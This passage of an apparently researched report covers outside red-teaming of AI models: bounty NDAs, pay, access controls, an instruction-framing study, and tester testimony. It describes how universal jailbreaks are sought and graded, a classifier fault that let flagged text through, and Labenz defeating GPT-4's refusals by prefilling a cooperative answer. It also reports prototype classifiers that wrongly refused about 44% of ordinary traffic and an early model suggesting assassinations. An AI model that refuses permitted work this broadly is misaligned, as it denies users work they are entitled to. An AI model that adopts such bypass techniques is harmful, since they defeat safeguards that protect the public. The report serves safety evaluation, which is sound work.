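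If someone taking part in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties found a prompt that defeated both companies' safeguards, sending it to OpenAI would therefore seem to breach Anthropic's rules, and sending it to Anthropic might breach OpenAI's. The full agreements may allow for this, and a sensible company would probably give permission. But the tester would have to ask first, and the second company would remain exposed in the meantime. This seems to me the hardest of the published restrictions to defend, because privately warning another developer would not make the prompt public.

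#### HackerOne's changes in July 2026

Software security has a custom of openness, but HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, updated on 27 July 2026, let companies choose among several disclosure settings. By default, a report marked as resolved becomes public within 30 days of a request to publish it if neither side objects. Another setting requires the company's approval, and a third prohibits publishing any report.

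The update also made it harder for researchers to publish without the company's consent as a last resort. The previous version, HackerOne's 2019 *Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines*, let a researcher publish if 180 days had passed and the company was "unable or unwilling" to provide a timetable. The 2026 version allows this only if the company has failed to answer a formal request for 180 days and the researcher has followed up at least every 30 days. A company can therefore now keep a report secret by refusing the request. Even if the company never answers, the programme's own policy can forbid publication.

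Both versions impose strict non-disclosure on private programmes by default and advise anyone who intends to publish to stay out of them. The 2019 version also suggested that such people report directly to the company outside the programme or use HackerOne's disclosure assistance. The 2026 version drops both suggestions. The changes make little difference to Anthropic's testers, whose programme was always private, but they bring the rules for some public software programmes closer to those for red teaming.

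### A fixed jailbreak, one year later

Suppose a tester finds and reports a universal jailbreak, and the developer fixes it. A year later, the tester wants to publish an article that discloses her part in the programme, reproduces the prompt, explains why it worked, quotes the model's answers and describes how the developer responded.

If she found the jailbreak on a project for OpenAI's network, a year's wait probably makes no difference, because the work may be confidential indefinitely. She can publish separate research on public models. If OpenAI has described the flaw in a system card, she can probably discuss the card's contents, though she would be wise to check her NDA before adding details from memory. The announcement doesn't specify whether she may name the project she worked on.

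The NDA for one of OpenAI's biology bounties covers nearly everything in the red-teamer's draft. It covers the prompt and the model's answers. It also covers findings, which include her explanation of why the attack worked, and communications, which she drew on to describe OpenAI's response. She could write about the bounty as OpenAI announced it, and she might be able to say that she took part, but she should ask first.

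Anthropic's terms let a red-teamer say that the programme exists and that Anthropic selected her for it. She can't publish her jailbreak prompt, even if it no longer works, or explain which part of the classifier it got past. Even the statement "I found a universal jailbreak" appears to need permission, because it reveals something about the programme beyond her participation. Her best chance of publishing more is to send Anthropic a draft that leaves out the test questions and the model's answers, and ask for consent. If Anthropic doesn't reply, HackerOne's 180-day rule won't let her publish, because the programme's policy overrides it.

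It would be much easier for her to publish if she had found a software flaw instead. Under Anthropic's public security bounty, she could publish once she had written confirmation, and the company would have little reason to withhold it after a year with the flaw fixed. Under OpenAI's 2024 rules, the target date for authorising publication would have passed about nine months earlier.

Suppose that she never joined a private programme and found the jailbreak on the public version of Claude. Anyone can report universal jailbreaks related to biological threats through a form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page. She wouldn't be bound by the bounty's NDA because she hadn't signed it, but Anthropic's terms of use would still apply. She might also lack a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith and within stated rules. Anthropic's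 security bounty offers protection from legal action only for research within its policy, which excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI's 2024 rules did extend safe harbour to research on model behaviour if researchers followed the policy, including its rule about waiting for authorisation.

The outsider therefore has more freedom to publish than the tester, but less assurance about how the developer will respond. The tester gives up most of that freedom in return for authorised access and the chance of a reward.

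### What the summaries leave out

A tester can't learn from the public pages how much a breach might cost. An NDA can set the damages in advance or leave a court to calculate the loss, which would be difficult for a leaked jailbreak. HackerOne's general terms exclude claims for lost profits and other indirect losses. They also cap HackerOne's liability to a tester at $1,000, but set no matching cap on the tester's liability. The developer's NDA is a separate contract and may have different limits or none.

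The summaries don't name a governing law either, which matters because testers live all over the world. The GPT-4 cohort included people in Nairobi and Valencia. A tester in either city might give in to a claim just because of the expense of defending it in an American court. Local law might also treat some restrictions differently.

None of the pages mentions a non-disparagement clause, which is a promise not to criticise the company, but the full agreements may contain one. Without such a clause, a tester could say that she thought a developer's safeguards were poor, but the ban on sharing communications or "any other information" would prevent her from supporting the criticism with facts from the programme.

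The most serious omission is that none of the published summaries says a tester may go to a regulator or the police if she believes a company is about to release a model with a dangerous flaw that it has decided not to fix. HackerOne's general terms also have no exception for such reports, or for information that a court orders someone to reveal. The law may protect her whatever the contract says, and the full NDAs may say so explicitly, as many do. But a tester without a lawyer could easily read "any other information related to the Program" and conclude that she has to stay silent.

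## Payment figures: what testers earn and what they give in return

Developers pay outside testers either by the hour or by result. A tester paid by the hour earns the same whether or not she finds anything, so the developer bears the risk of an unsuccessful search. In a bounty, the testers bear that risk, and someone who works for a month without getting past the safeguards usually earns nothing.

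The choice between offering a prize and paying by the hour depends partly on whether the developer can define a success in advance. This is fairly easy for a universal jailbreak, which either gets the model to answer the set questions or doesn't. It would have been hard to offer a prize for discovering that GPT-4 made up more facts in Farsi than in English, because nobody knew about the fault. Developers therefore tend to pay by the hour for open-ended exploration.

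### Hourly rates

Most of the GPT-4 testers Murgia interviewed earned about $100 an hour. At 10 to 40 hours each, that comes to $1,000 to $4,000 per person. If all 50 testers in the cohort earned the same rate, OpenAI spent $50,000 to $200,000 on their fees.

OpenAI (2023) promised to pay members in its call for applications to the network, but it gave no rate and doesn't seem to have published one since. A member who worked only five hours in a year would earn $500 at the $100 an hour that the GPT-4 testers reported.

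For 2026, the best evidence comes from job advertisements. They show what a firm offers, which may differ from what people end up earning.

- Mercor advertises $70 to $84 an hour for its freelance AI safety red-teamers.
- For the full-time specialist post with a separate staffing company, Mercor gives a range of $60 to $90.
- Mercor's *AI Security Analyst Remote $111/hr* (2026), dated 20 March, offered $50 to $111 for red-teaming models and agents. The headline figure is the top of the range.
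- Mercor's *AI Safety Expert*, a contract that requires experience with jailbreaks or similar attacks, offered $48 to $62.
- A part-time post on Claru's website in January 2026 seems to have paid $35 to $45. The page prints the rate as "$3545/hr", evidently without its dash.

Most of these rates are below $100, but pay hasn't necessarily fallen since GPT-4. OpenAI directly recruited academics and other specialists to test that model, while the advertisements cover a wider range of work. Mercor told applicants in another advertisement that pay varies with the customer, the expertise required and the sensitivity of the material. A virologist whom a developer approaches privately can probably ask for more than any of these figures.

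The tester earns less than the developer pays. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, estimates that Mercor pays contractors 60–70% of its gross revenue. If that share holds for red teaming, a tester earning $70 to $84 an hour costs the customer roughly $100 to $140 an hour. A developer that hires through Mercor may therefore spend as much per hour as OpenAI spent on the GPT-4 testers, or more, but it doesn't have to find and check people itself.

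### Bounty prizes

When Anthropic announced its 2024 round, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no tech company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. This was a slight overstatement, since Anthropic already had an invite-only bounty for such flaws. Top prizes have risen considerably since then.

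| Programme | Top prize | What wins it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | $15,000 | A novel universal jailbreak, tested on ten questions |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | $25,000 | A verified universal jailbreak |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | $25,000 | The first prompt to answer all ten questions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, August 2025 | $25,000 | The first prompt to answer all ten questions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | $25,000 | The first prompt to answer all five questions |
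| OpenAI, ongoing programme, July 2026 | $50,000 | A universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, current programme | $35,000 | Each novel universal jailbreak |

OpenAI's first two rounds also had a $10,000 prize for the first team to answer all ten questions with several different prompts. OpenAI dropped the prize for GPT-5.5 and limited testing to the desktop version of Codex, its coding tool. The winning prompt had to work in a new chat without triggering moderation.

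In July 2026, OpenAI doubled the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It didn't explain the increase. Better safeguards may have made jailbreaks harder to find, or the company may now consider them more dangerous. Prizes also have to compete with other sources of income, including illicitly reselling access to models.

Conventional security flaws can still earn more than a universal jailbreak. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI added bonuses to its security bounty, which can bring the reward for an exceptional critical flaw to $172,000. The base reward for such a flaw is still up to $100,000. An ordinary critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT earns up to $30,000 before bonuses, less than the jailbreak prize. The bonuses reward high-quality reports and loyal participants. OpenAI's announcements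 of its biology bounties mention no such bonuses.

### What "first" and "sole discretion" mean for a participant

In the OpenAI rounds that reserved the main prize for the first success, a tester could solve the whole challenge and still have no right to a reward. If one participant submitted a working prompt on Monday and another submitted a different one on Tuesday, only the first could win the main prize. OpenAI also offered smaller awards for "partial wins" at its discretion, but it's unclear whether a complete jailbreak that came second would count as one.

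This rule encourages people to submit a prompt as soon as it succeeds, before testing how widely it applies, and gives them little reason to share promising ideas with rivals. The July 2026 announcement offers the reward for "a universal jailbreak" and doesn't use the word "first", so OpenAI may now pay more than one winner.

Anthropic offers its prize for each novel universal jailbreak, so several people can win. A technique that someone else has already reported might not count as novel, and participants can't check for earlier reports because they are confidential.

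Anthropic also reserves the right to decide what counts as a substantial amount of harmful information, according to its "sole criteria and discretion". It pays on a sliding scale, based on an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. The programme page doesn't show the rubric or describe an appeal process. American courts often expect a company to use such discretion in good faith, but a lawsuit could easily cost more than the disputed prize.

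To grade the 2024 round, according to Sharma and colleagues, Anthropic first put the ten questions to helpful-only models and listed the key information in their answers. HackerOne's staff then used Claude to check how much of that information each tester had obtained. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the average helpful-only answer, so if that average was 10 out of 12, a tester would need 5. The reward grew with the number of questions answered.

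For most of the programme, testers could resubmit once after hearing which answers had passed, though they never saw their scores. Anthropic also required message IDs from its own systems so it could check that the model had produced the answers.

Testers learned to exploit the grading rubric. Some reworded a dangerous question until it was nearly harmless, and others got the model to write at such length that it was bound to mention some of the right terms. Sharma and colleagues judged many of the high-scoring answers to be much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggested. Some of the prize money therefore probably went to people who were better at exploiting the rubric than at getting past the safeguards. Testers paid by the hour have less reason to do this, but they also have less reason to work quickly.

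### What the 2024 bounty cost

Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total, including almost $3,000 for answering surveys. It received 113 reports and excluded 28 from its main analysis, mostly because they were inapplicable or off topic. None of the reports answered all ten questions, even at the half-detail standard. One seemed to succeed, but it relied on a fault that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it.

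Comparing this with hourly pay requires knowing how long the testers worked. Anthropic didn't ask them to keep timesheets, so Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours from usage logs. They divided time into equal blocks and counted a tester as active in any block in which she sent a query. With ten-minute blocks, someone who sent queries at 2:01, 2:04 and 2:31 would be counted as active in two blocks, or 20 minutes.

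The result depends heavily on the length of the block, since short blocks miss the time people spend thinking between queries and long ones include time when they have left their desks. Sharma and colleagues therefore surveyed testers during the programme and chose the block length that best matched the total hours reported by 69 of them. The fee for answering didn't depend on the hours reported.

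This method gave a mean estimate of 4,720 hours for all participants, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,241 to 7,417. To get the interval, Sharma and colleagues repeatedly resampled the survey answers. They also split the respondents at random into groups of 45 and 24, fitted the model to the larger group and tested it on the smaller one. They widened the interval until it contained the smaller group's reported total in 90% of the splits.

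Automated queries could have inflated the estimate, but excluding those sent too fast for a person changed the mean by less than 150 hours. A more serious weakness, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, is that respondents may have overstated how long they worked. They may also have worked differently from the testers who didn't answer the survey.

The table compares Anthropic's actual spending with the $100 an hour that GPT-4 testers reported and with $35 an hour, the lowest rate in the advertisements above.

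| | Low estimate | Mean estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 3,241 | 4,720 | 7,417 |
| Cost at $100 an hour | $324,000 | $472,000 | $742,000 |
| Cost at $35 an hour | $113,000 | $165,000 | $260,000 |
| Anthropic's $95,000 per hour worked | $29 | $20 | $13 |

Based on the mean estimate of hours worked, Anthropic's bounty was about a fifth of what it would have paid at $100 an hour. Even at the lowest rate and the lowest estimate of hours, hourly pay would have cost more than the bounty.

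The 183 active testers worked about 26 hours each on average, well within the range for the GPT-4 cohort, and received an average of about $520. A GPT-4 tester on $100 an hour would have earned $2,600 for the same time. The bounty money was also shared unevenly. Sharma and colleagues don't break the payments down by person, but the active testers submitted only 113 reports, some of them from the same people, so at least 70 testers submitted none and can't have won a prize.

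The comparison overstates the bounty's savings in some ways. The $95,000 doesn't seem to include HackerOne's fees, the staff time spent on reports or the cost of running the model. Anthropic also paid less because nobody found a universal jailbreak, though it would have had to pay about 25 more full prizes of $15,000 to reach $472,000. A developer paying $100 an hour would probably have hired fewer, more experienced people instead of buying 4,720 hours from a group that included newcomers.

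Low pay also limits what can be concluded from the result. Ignoring smaller awards, someone who values her time at $100 an hour and expects to spend 40 hours on an attack needs at least a 27% chance of winning $15,000 to make the attempt worthwhile, but only an 8% chance if the prize is $50,000. The best attackers may have had better-paid work in 2024, and those who took part could stop once the answers they obtained were half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that testers might have found stronger attacks with sufficient incentives. The failure to find a universal jailbreak is still good evidence about the safeguards, but only against the effort testers would make for this pay.

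### The right to use what testers submit

Anthropic may indefinitely use, store, share and publish everything participants submit in connection with its current programme, for safety research, model development and related purposes. It may do so "without further obligation to Participant", so it owes them no further payment and apparently no credit.

The clause covers data submitted to Anthropic's "products and services", which very likely includes every prompt a tester types into the model as well as her formal reports. Failed attempts are also useful to a developer, and the Claru advertisement describes them as "valuable negative evidence". An hourly tester earns money for failed attempts, but a bounty participant generally doesn't, even though Anthropic can keep them.

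Sharma and colleagues show how a developer can reuse this material. They ran a random 10% of the queries from the 2024 bounty against several versions of the system. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a helpful-only model, 14% against one with ordinary safety training, and 0.5% against one that also had both input and output classifiers. The testers' queries were thus used to compare defences, including ones the testers had never seen. It is unclear whether the 2024 participants had agreed to the same clause.

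The clause doesn't transfer ownership, so a tester may keep whatever rights she had in her prompts. These rights are worth little while the NDA stops her from publishing a jailbreak that Anthropic can publish without asking her. A fairer clause could promise credit to testers who want it, or let them publish anything the company has already published.

### Contractor status

Mercor hires its AI safety red-teamers as independent contractors. It pays them weekly for the hours they work, so they earn money even if they find nothing. But it warns that a project may be extended, shortened or ended early depending on its needs and their performance, so they may run out of work.

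Cincinnatus, the staffing company, employs the full-time specialist, runs the payroll and provides benefits, while the AI lab directs the daily work. The advertised rate comes to between $2,100 and $3,150 before tax for a week of about 35 hours. The freelance rate looks similar, but contractors in the United States normally pay both halves of their social security contributions and buy their own health insurance.

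Employment status also explains how a bounty can pay so little. American employers generally must pay employees at least the minimum wage for every hour they work. Bounty participants normally aren't employees, so they can lawfully work for weeks and receive nothing. This may be reasonable for a hobbyist who enjoys the puzzle, but it is a poor way to earn a living.

### Payment in credits and reputation

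Some testers may receive no money. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues argue in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) that AI companies get access to outside experts by compensating them in "clout, API credits, job opportunities, or bragging rights rather than dollars". API credits are prepaid use of a company's models. The four researchers work at Microsoft, but their essay uses no internal company information or new fieldwork.

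The criticism is too sweeping for GPT-4, one of the essay's examples, because most of the testers Murgia interviewed reported cash payments. At least one member of that cohort, however, took no pay. OpenAI later promised to pay everyone who works on a network project, which partly answers the complaint, but without a published rate outsiders can't judge whether the pay is fair.

Testers who sign an NDA gain less reputation from their work. Anthropic's participants can mention their selection to future clients, but not their findings. They also receive free model access, but this has little value as compensation because Anthropic restricts it to authorised red teaming.

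### Disturbing material

Red teaming can be unpleasant work, especially for skilled testers, who see worse material. Gillespie and colleagues describe how a tester may have to play a harasser, sex trafficker or terrorist, invent a plan such a person might follow, and then read what the model produces. Some testers first study real extremist groups to make their attacks convincing.

There is little direct evidence of harm to red-teamers. Gillespie and colleagues cite one study that found red-teamers face psychological challenges similar to those of content moderators, who remove harmful posts from social media. Research on moderators has documented post-traumatic stress disorder and other symptoms that last long after the job ends. But many moderators do the work full time for months or years, so these findings may not apply to someone who tests a model for 20 hours.

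Because red-teamers help to create the material, they also face a risk that moderators mostly don't. Gillespie and colleagues call the possible result "moral injury", or distress at having acted against one's own moral code. A tester who spends a week persuading a model to write racist abuse may feel guilty even though she did it to improve the safeguards. The risk probably varies a lot by subject, since work on child safety or hate speech is much more likely to upset people than biology bounties, which mostly produce technical text.

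Organisers can warn testers about what they may see, let them choose or refuse topics, encourage breaks and monitor their mood. Anthropic consulted trust and safety professionals when it designed protections for the crowdworkers in its early red teaming. Companies sometimes give professional red-teamers access to counselling, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that people may avoid it because of stigma or fear for their jobs. They also criticise organisers who treat unused on-call therapists as proof that an event was safe. Volunteers and crowdworkers get only the support that the organiser chooses to provide.

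OpenAI's call for its network, the two companies' bounty pages and Mercor's advertisement for freelance red-teamers don't mention psychological support. Developers may arrange it privately for particular campaigns.

Confidentiality makes the problem worse. Gillespie and colleagues consider support from coworkers, friends and family one of the most effective protections, and note that NDAs have prevented content moderators from speaking about their working conditions. A child safety specialist in OpenAI's network could presumably tell a friend that a project had upset her, but her NDA might stop her from explaining why. The published summaries don't say whether a tester may describe the work to a therapist. Developers could clarify this by adding one sentence to the agreement, at almost no risk to their secrets.

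## Developers' technical accounts: how access is limited in each campaign

Besides requiring an NDA, a developer can protect its secrets by limiting what testers learn. For each campaign, it decides which model they test, how they access it, what it tells them and how long they have access. Technical papers and system cards describe many of these decisions, though only from the developer's side.

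### One campaign from start to finish

Anthropic's 2024 bounty for universal jailbreaks is the best-documented campaign. Anthropic chose 405 testers from their written applications and gave them access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was already public, guarded by unreleased prototype safety classifiers. According to Sharma and colleagues, the prototypes were so strict that the system refused about 44% of traffic from Claude.ai, the company's chat service.

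This limited what a leak could reveal, since the model was not secret and Anthropic could hardly have sold a system that refused so many requests. It also limited what the campaign could prove, because the testers never directly attacked the classifiers Anthropic built later, which wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. Those classifiers stopped more attacks than the prototypes did on a sample of the testers' old queries, but Sharma and colleagues warn that the comparison may not be fully representative.

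The announcement, reprinted in HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, promised testers "a controlled environment". Testers could use Anthropic's web console or its API, which lets a program send queries directly, and some probably automated part of their work.

Anthropic gave the testers the ten questions, feedback on which answers had passed, and a description of how the system was built. Real attackers would usually know less, so the description made the test harder for the safeguards. It also told hundreds of people how an unreleased defence worked. Anthropic later published the general design but left out some details for security.

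HackerOne's staff collected and graded the testers' reports, but Sharma and colleagues don't describe how Anthropic ended the testers' access. After the next round, in May 2025, Anthropic moved the participants to a newer model. Similarly, OpenAI ended testing of GPT-5.5 on 27 July 2026 and then accepted only attacks on GPT-5.6. Testers could presumably still use GPT-5.5 as ordinary customers, but they no longer had permission to attack it.

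It is less clear what testers must do with the material they still have. In its separate security bounty, Anthropic forbids researchers to keep any data they collect. Its public terms for the model safety bounty have no such rule, and neither do OpenAI's announcements of its biology bounties, though the full NDAs may require testers to delete their notes. Ahmad and colleagues set out four steps for an OpenAI campaign. The last is turning the findings into automated tests, and none is for ending access.

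Jailbreaks remain useful to the developer after a campaign ends. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had checked that its GPT-6 Astra model could withstand jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods.

### OpenAI's four types of access

Ahmad and colleagues describe four versions of a model that a developer might give to testers, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. They don't discuss what a leak of each version would expose, so the last column of the table is an inference.

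| Version | What testers can learn | Drawbacks | What a leak could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | What the model is starting to be able to do | Hard to use, and may not show the model's full abilities | An unprotected model, and early evidence of what it can do |
| Early model with partial safeguards | Whether the model itself refuses harmful requests, and what further training has added to its abilities | Doesn't show how safe the finished product will be | A weakly protected model, and gaps the developer may still be closing |
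| Full safeguards, before release | Whether the filters around the model work too | May lack the monitoring and enforcement of the live service | Attacks that may still work on launch day, and hints about the launch |
| Released product | How all the protections work together | Comes after the public has access | Attacks that anyone can use immediately |

Controls on accounts matter most early in development, because someone who got into a model without safeguards wouldn't need a jailbreak to misuse it. Near the launch and after it, controlling testers' reports becomes more important, because once the model is public, anyone could use a leaked jailbreak to get around its safeguards.

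Early testing gives the developer more time to act on the results, but they may be out of date by the launch. Late testing can find faults that only appear when all the parts run together. In Anthropic's 2024 bounty, the one apparent universal jailbreak relied on an error in the surrounding software that let through up to 128 tokens, or fragments of text, after the classifier had flagged the output. Testing the classifier on its own would probably have missed the error.

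Ahmad and colleagues call their list illustrative, and two important arrangements don't fit neatly into it. One is the helpful-only model, which lacks the usual refusals, like an early model without safeguards, but is much easier to use. This makes it one of the best versions for measuring how dangerous a model could be, and probably the worst one to leak. For outside assessments, OpenAI says it normally provides models intended for public use and allows deeper access only when the work requires it. It says such access needs strict security measures but doesn't describe them.

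The other arrangement puts new safeguards on an older model. Anthropic did this in 2024, and again in May 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A leak could then expose the safeguards but not the next model. But the safeguards may work differently on the model they are meant for. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes a public contest in which people attacked similar defences on the older Claude Opus 4.8. The defences included a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal activity. Anthropic had to train a separate probe for each model, so the contest didn't test the exact defences that would protect Fable 5.

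### How Anthropic limits its bounty testers

Participants in Anthropic's current bounty use a free alias that mirrors the company's most advanced model and the classifiers deployed on it. The separate alias probably lets Anthropic distinguish test traffic from customer traffic and switch off testers' access without affecting anyone else. Anthropic forbids testers from using the free access for their own work, but the alias doesn't prevent this, so the company would have to detect it in its usage records.

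It is unclear whether the alias works only for approved accounts. If it isn't restricted this way, anyone who learned the name could use it. Normally this would reveal little, because the alias mirrors a system that is already in use. The risk is greater during Anthropic's occasional side programmes on classifiers it hasn't launched.

Participants must also open their Claude account with their HackerOne email address. Anthropic's security bounty has the same rule, which Anthropic says helps it investigate and confirm reports. Researchers in the security bounty must also add their HackerOne username to each request, a requirement that doesn't appear in the public terms for the model safety bounty.

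The email rule links an account to a HackerOne member, so Anthropic can trace suspicious queries to someone it can contact or remove. But the rule does not show who is using the account, and a tester could lend her password to a friend. She could also try a jailbreak from an ordinary account under another address, though Anthropic might spot the same attack in both places. The company has a reason to compare testers' reports with what its monitoring caught, because one of the programme's stated aims is to test whether that monitoring can detect vulnerabilities.

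Anthropic shares the test questions only with accepted participants. This is the most clearly preventive of its measures, because rejected applicants never receive the questions. Accepted testers can still copy them, and if everyone has the same list, a leaked copy doesn't show who leaked it. To trace leaks, a developer could give each tester slightly different wording, but this would make their results harder to compare, and there is no public sign that Anthropic does it.

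More realistic questions make a better test but would do more damage if they leaked, because a list of them could help an attacker even without the answers. Anthropic avoided hazardous questions in 2024, but after the campaign Sharma and colleagues recommended questions that closely match what a real attacker would need to know.

A leaked list is also hard to replace because questions vary in difficulty. In 2024, only four reports included a passing answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 included one to the easiest. A new list might therefore be easier or harder than the old one, and Anthropic could mistake the difference for a change in its safeguards.

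The last measure is the message identifier, a code that Anthropic's systems attach to each exchange with the model. In 2024, testers had to include these codes in their reports. Anthropic used the codes to retrieve the original exchanges and grade them again, but only for reports whose answers passed on at least two questions. This check made it very hard to win a large reward with invented or edited answers.

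If a jailbreak leaks online, the developer can also search its usage records for the same text and find the account that first used it. This is less useful if the leaker rewrote the jailbreak, or if several testers had used the same published technique. The developer also can't tell from the records whether someone photographed a screen or described an attack in conversation.

Some organisations have more privacy from the developer than these testers do. Where necessary, OpenAI gives outside evaluation groups "zero-data retention", which normally means that the company doesn't store their queries or the model's answers. This protects the groups' test questions but removes a way of tracing leaks. OpenAI hasn't said that it offers zero-data retention to individual testers.

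### How instructions affect what testers find

A developer can also limit a campaign through the instructions it gives testers. Ahmad and colleagues say these may describe the model and its existing safeguards, list the risks to focus on, and explain how to record results. This information helps testers work faster but also increases what they could leak.

When OpenAI wants to discover new risks, it often gives testers open-ended instructions. Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 showed that its protections against misleading images and pictures of self-harm were weak. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty was much narrower, with five set questions. A participant who noticed that the model gave poor medical advice would have had no reason to pursue it.

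Narrow instructions make results easier to compare and reduce the number of secrets a developer has to share, but they may also make testers less successful. Feffer, Qian and colleagues tested this with simulated attackers in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026). They first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 38 used people and 190 were automated. They identified 13 ways the exercises differed, such as the length of the instructions, whether they included examples, and the time allowed, which ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks.

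For the experiment, Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions written for human testers, including ones from Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They had a language model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. The most general instructions might mention only physical harm, the next level named loss of life, and the most specific added one particular danger.

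An AI model then followed each set to write 100 attacks, and the researchers ran all of them against five target models, including the one that had written them. This gave 22,500 attempts, of which 20,812 produced usable results. Another AI model scored the responses from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or higher counted as a successful attack.

| Kind of harm | General instructions | More specific | Most specific |
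|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

More detailed instructions reduced the attack success rate for two kinds of harm, but the most specific instructions worked best for psychological harm. The effect also depended on the target. For physical harm, attacks on GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, succeeded 13.9% of the time with general instructions and 5.3% with the most specific ones. Feffer and colleagues think naming a severe danger explicitly made this model more likely to refuse.

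Other features of the instructions mattered more. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined harm and 18.7% when they didn't. The success rate was 18.0% with short instructions, 14.9% with medium-length ones and 19.2% with long ones. After adjusting for other differences, short instructions did best.

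The results for examples and definitions are less reliable than those for detail. Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied the level of detail, but whether the instructions had examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals they came from. Some other difference between the originals could explain the results for examples and definitions.

The researchers estimated that the odds of success typically changed by a factor of about 1.31 when the model under attack changed, and 1.24 when the kind of harm changed. The kind of harm a developer asks testers to look for may therefore affect the results almost as much as which model it gives them. The main patterns also held when the researchers used a leading commercial model as the attacker, and when they used one as the target.

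This is only indirect evidence about human testers. A person who sees something strange may abandon the instructions and investigate, which an automated attacker is less likely to do. The experiment also measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many different faults they exposed. The overall difference between the most general and the most specific instructions was just one percentage point, so it would be wrong to conclude that narrow instructions always make testers much less effective at their assigned task.

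The greater drawback of a narrow campaign is probably that it misses faults nobody looks for. Feffer and colleagues argue that an exercise can't show that a model is free of harms it didn't test for. They want organisers to publish their instructions or, where that would be dangerous, at least describe them using the 13 features. A developer could describe a biology bounty this way without revealing the questions.

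### What testers received in 2025 and 2026

Some individuals have had very deep access. For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI invited a panel of biology experts to try complete scenarios of their own on a helpful-only model. They scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI included the exercise in both system cards and calls it "probing" rather than red teaming, because the experts were measuring the model's abilities and not attacking particular safeguards. In its later account of the work, OpenAI doesn't say how many experts took part, how long they had the model or whether anyone supervised them.

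Bounty participants usually get a more limited version for longer. Testing in the GPT-5.5 bounty ran from 28 April to 27 July 2026, according to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*, though someone who applied at the deadline on 22 June had at most five weeks. The current OpenAI and Anthropic programmes have no announced end date.

The June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 is the clearest recent account of the access individuals receive before a release. Anthropic and the security company Gray Swan ran two contests to test the model's protections against misuse for cyberattacks. A small private contest used Fable 5 itself, and a public one used Opus 4.8 with similar protections. Participants worked inside Gray Swan's testing site, where they could write the model's standing instructions and use extra tools, including other AI models, but the model under attack had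 to do the main intellectual work.

By 5 June, the public contest had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believed represented roughly 1,000 hours of work. That is about 36 seconds per attempt. Two attempts succeeded on particular tasks, but no attempt produced a universal jailbreak. The private contest received 2,000 attempts, and none succeeded.

Anthropic acknowledges that its restrictions make these results less convincing. Participants had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks. Unlike Anthropic's in-house attacking software, they also couldn't go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a safeguard blocked them. Identity or other verification requirements and the short testing period also reduced the number of attempts in the private contest.

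The private result is weak evidence even without those restrictions. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 2,000 failures would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.15% at 95% confidence, which is 75 times the rate in the public contest. Attempts by the same person tend to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is greater. Anthropic protected Fable 5 by giving few people access to it, but it learned less about how well the safeguards worked.

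The UK AI Security Institute tested the final launch version of the same safeguards. Within a few hours, its staff found a jailbreak that worked for single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a long task. The institute warned against using these times to measure the safeguards' strength. Still, its progress suggests that the private contest's clean record was partly due to who took part and what they could do.

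Anthropic has since extended the private contest as hourly-paid work, because the task was so difficult and it wanted to keep participants interested. This gives already verified participants more time with Fable 5 without showing the model to more people.

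## Testers' testimony: what participants say happened

Developers' papers rarely mention disputes with testers. The most detailed public account of one comes from Nathan Labenz, who published the essay *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* in November 2023. About a year earlier, OpenAI had removed him from the GPT-4 red team after he discussed the model with people outside the company and took his concerns to a member of its board. He told the story at greater length in a podcast recording that the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours included in its interview with him.

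### Labenz's account

Labenz co-founded Waymark, a startup that makes video advertisements with AI. In August 2022, OpenAI gave Waymark, a customer, early access to an unnamed model that turned out to be GPT-4. Labenz was astonished by what it could do and asked to join a safety review. Staff invited him to the red team's Slack channel, and he mentions no application or vetting.

He dropped his other work and tested the model for two months, working 80 hours a week by his own estimate. That is nearly 700 hours, compared with the 10 to 40 hours that Murgia reported for the cohort. He had not asked for pay and took none, but later heard that others were getting $100 an hour.

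Labenz thought OpenAI ran the project poorly. He saw about 30 participants, only half of them active, and most had little skill at prompting language models. Staff offered little guidance or feedback. The early model would do anything he asked. When he played an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named some. Late in the project, OpenAI supplied a version that was supposed to refuse such requests. Labenz got past its refusals within minutes by writing the first words of a cooperative answer and letting the model continue. He says staff couldn't reproduce the problem, so he sent them screenshots.

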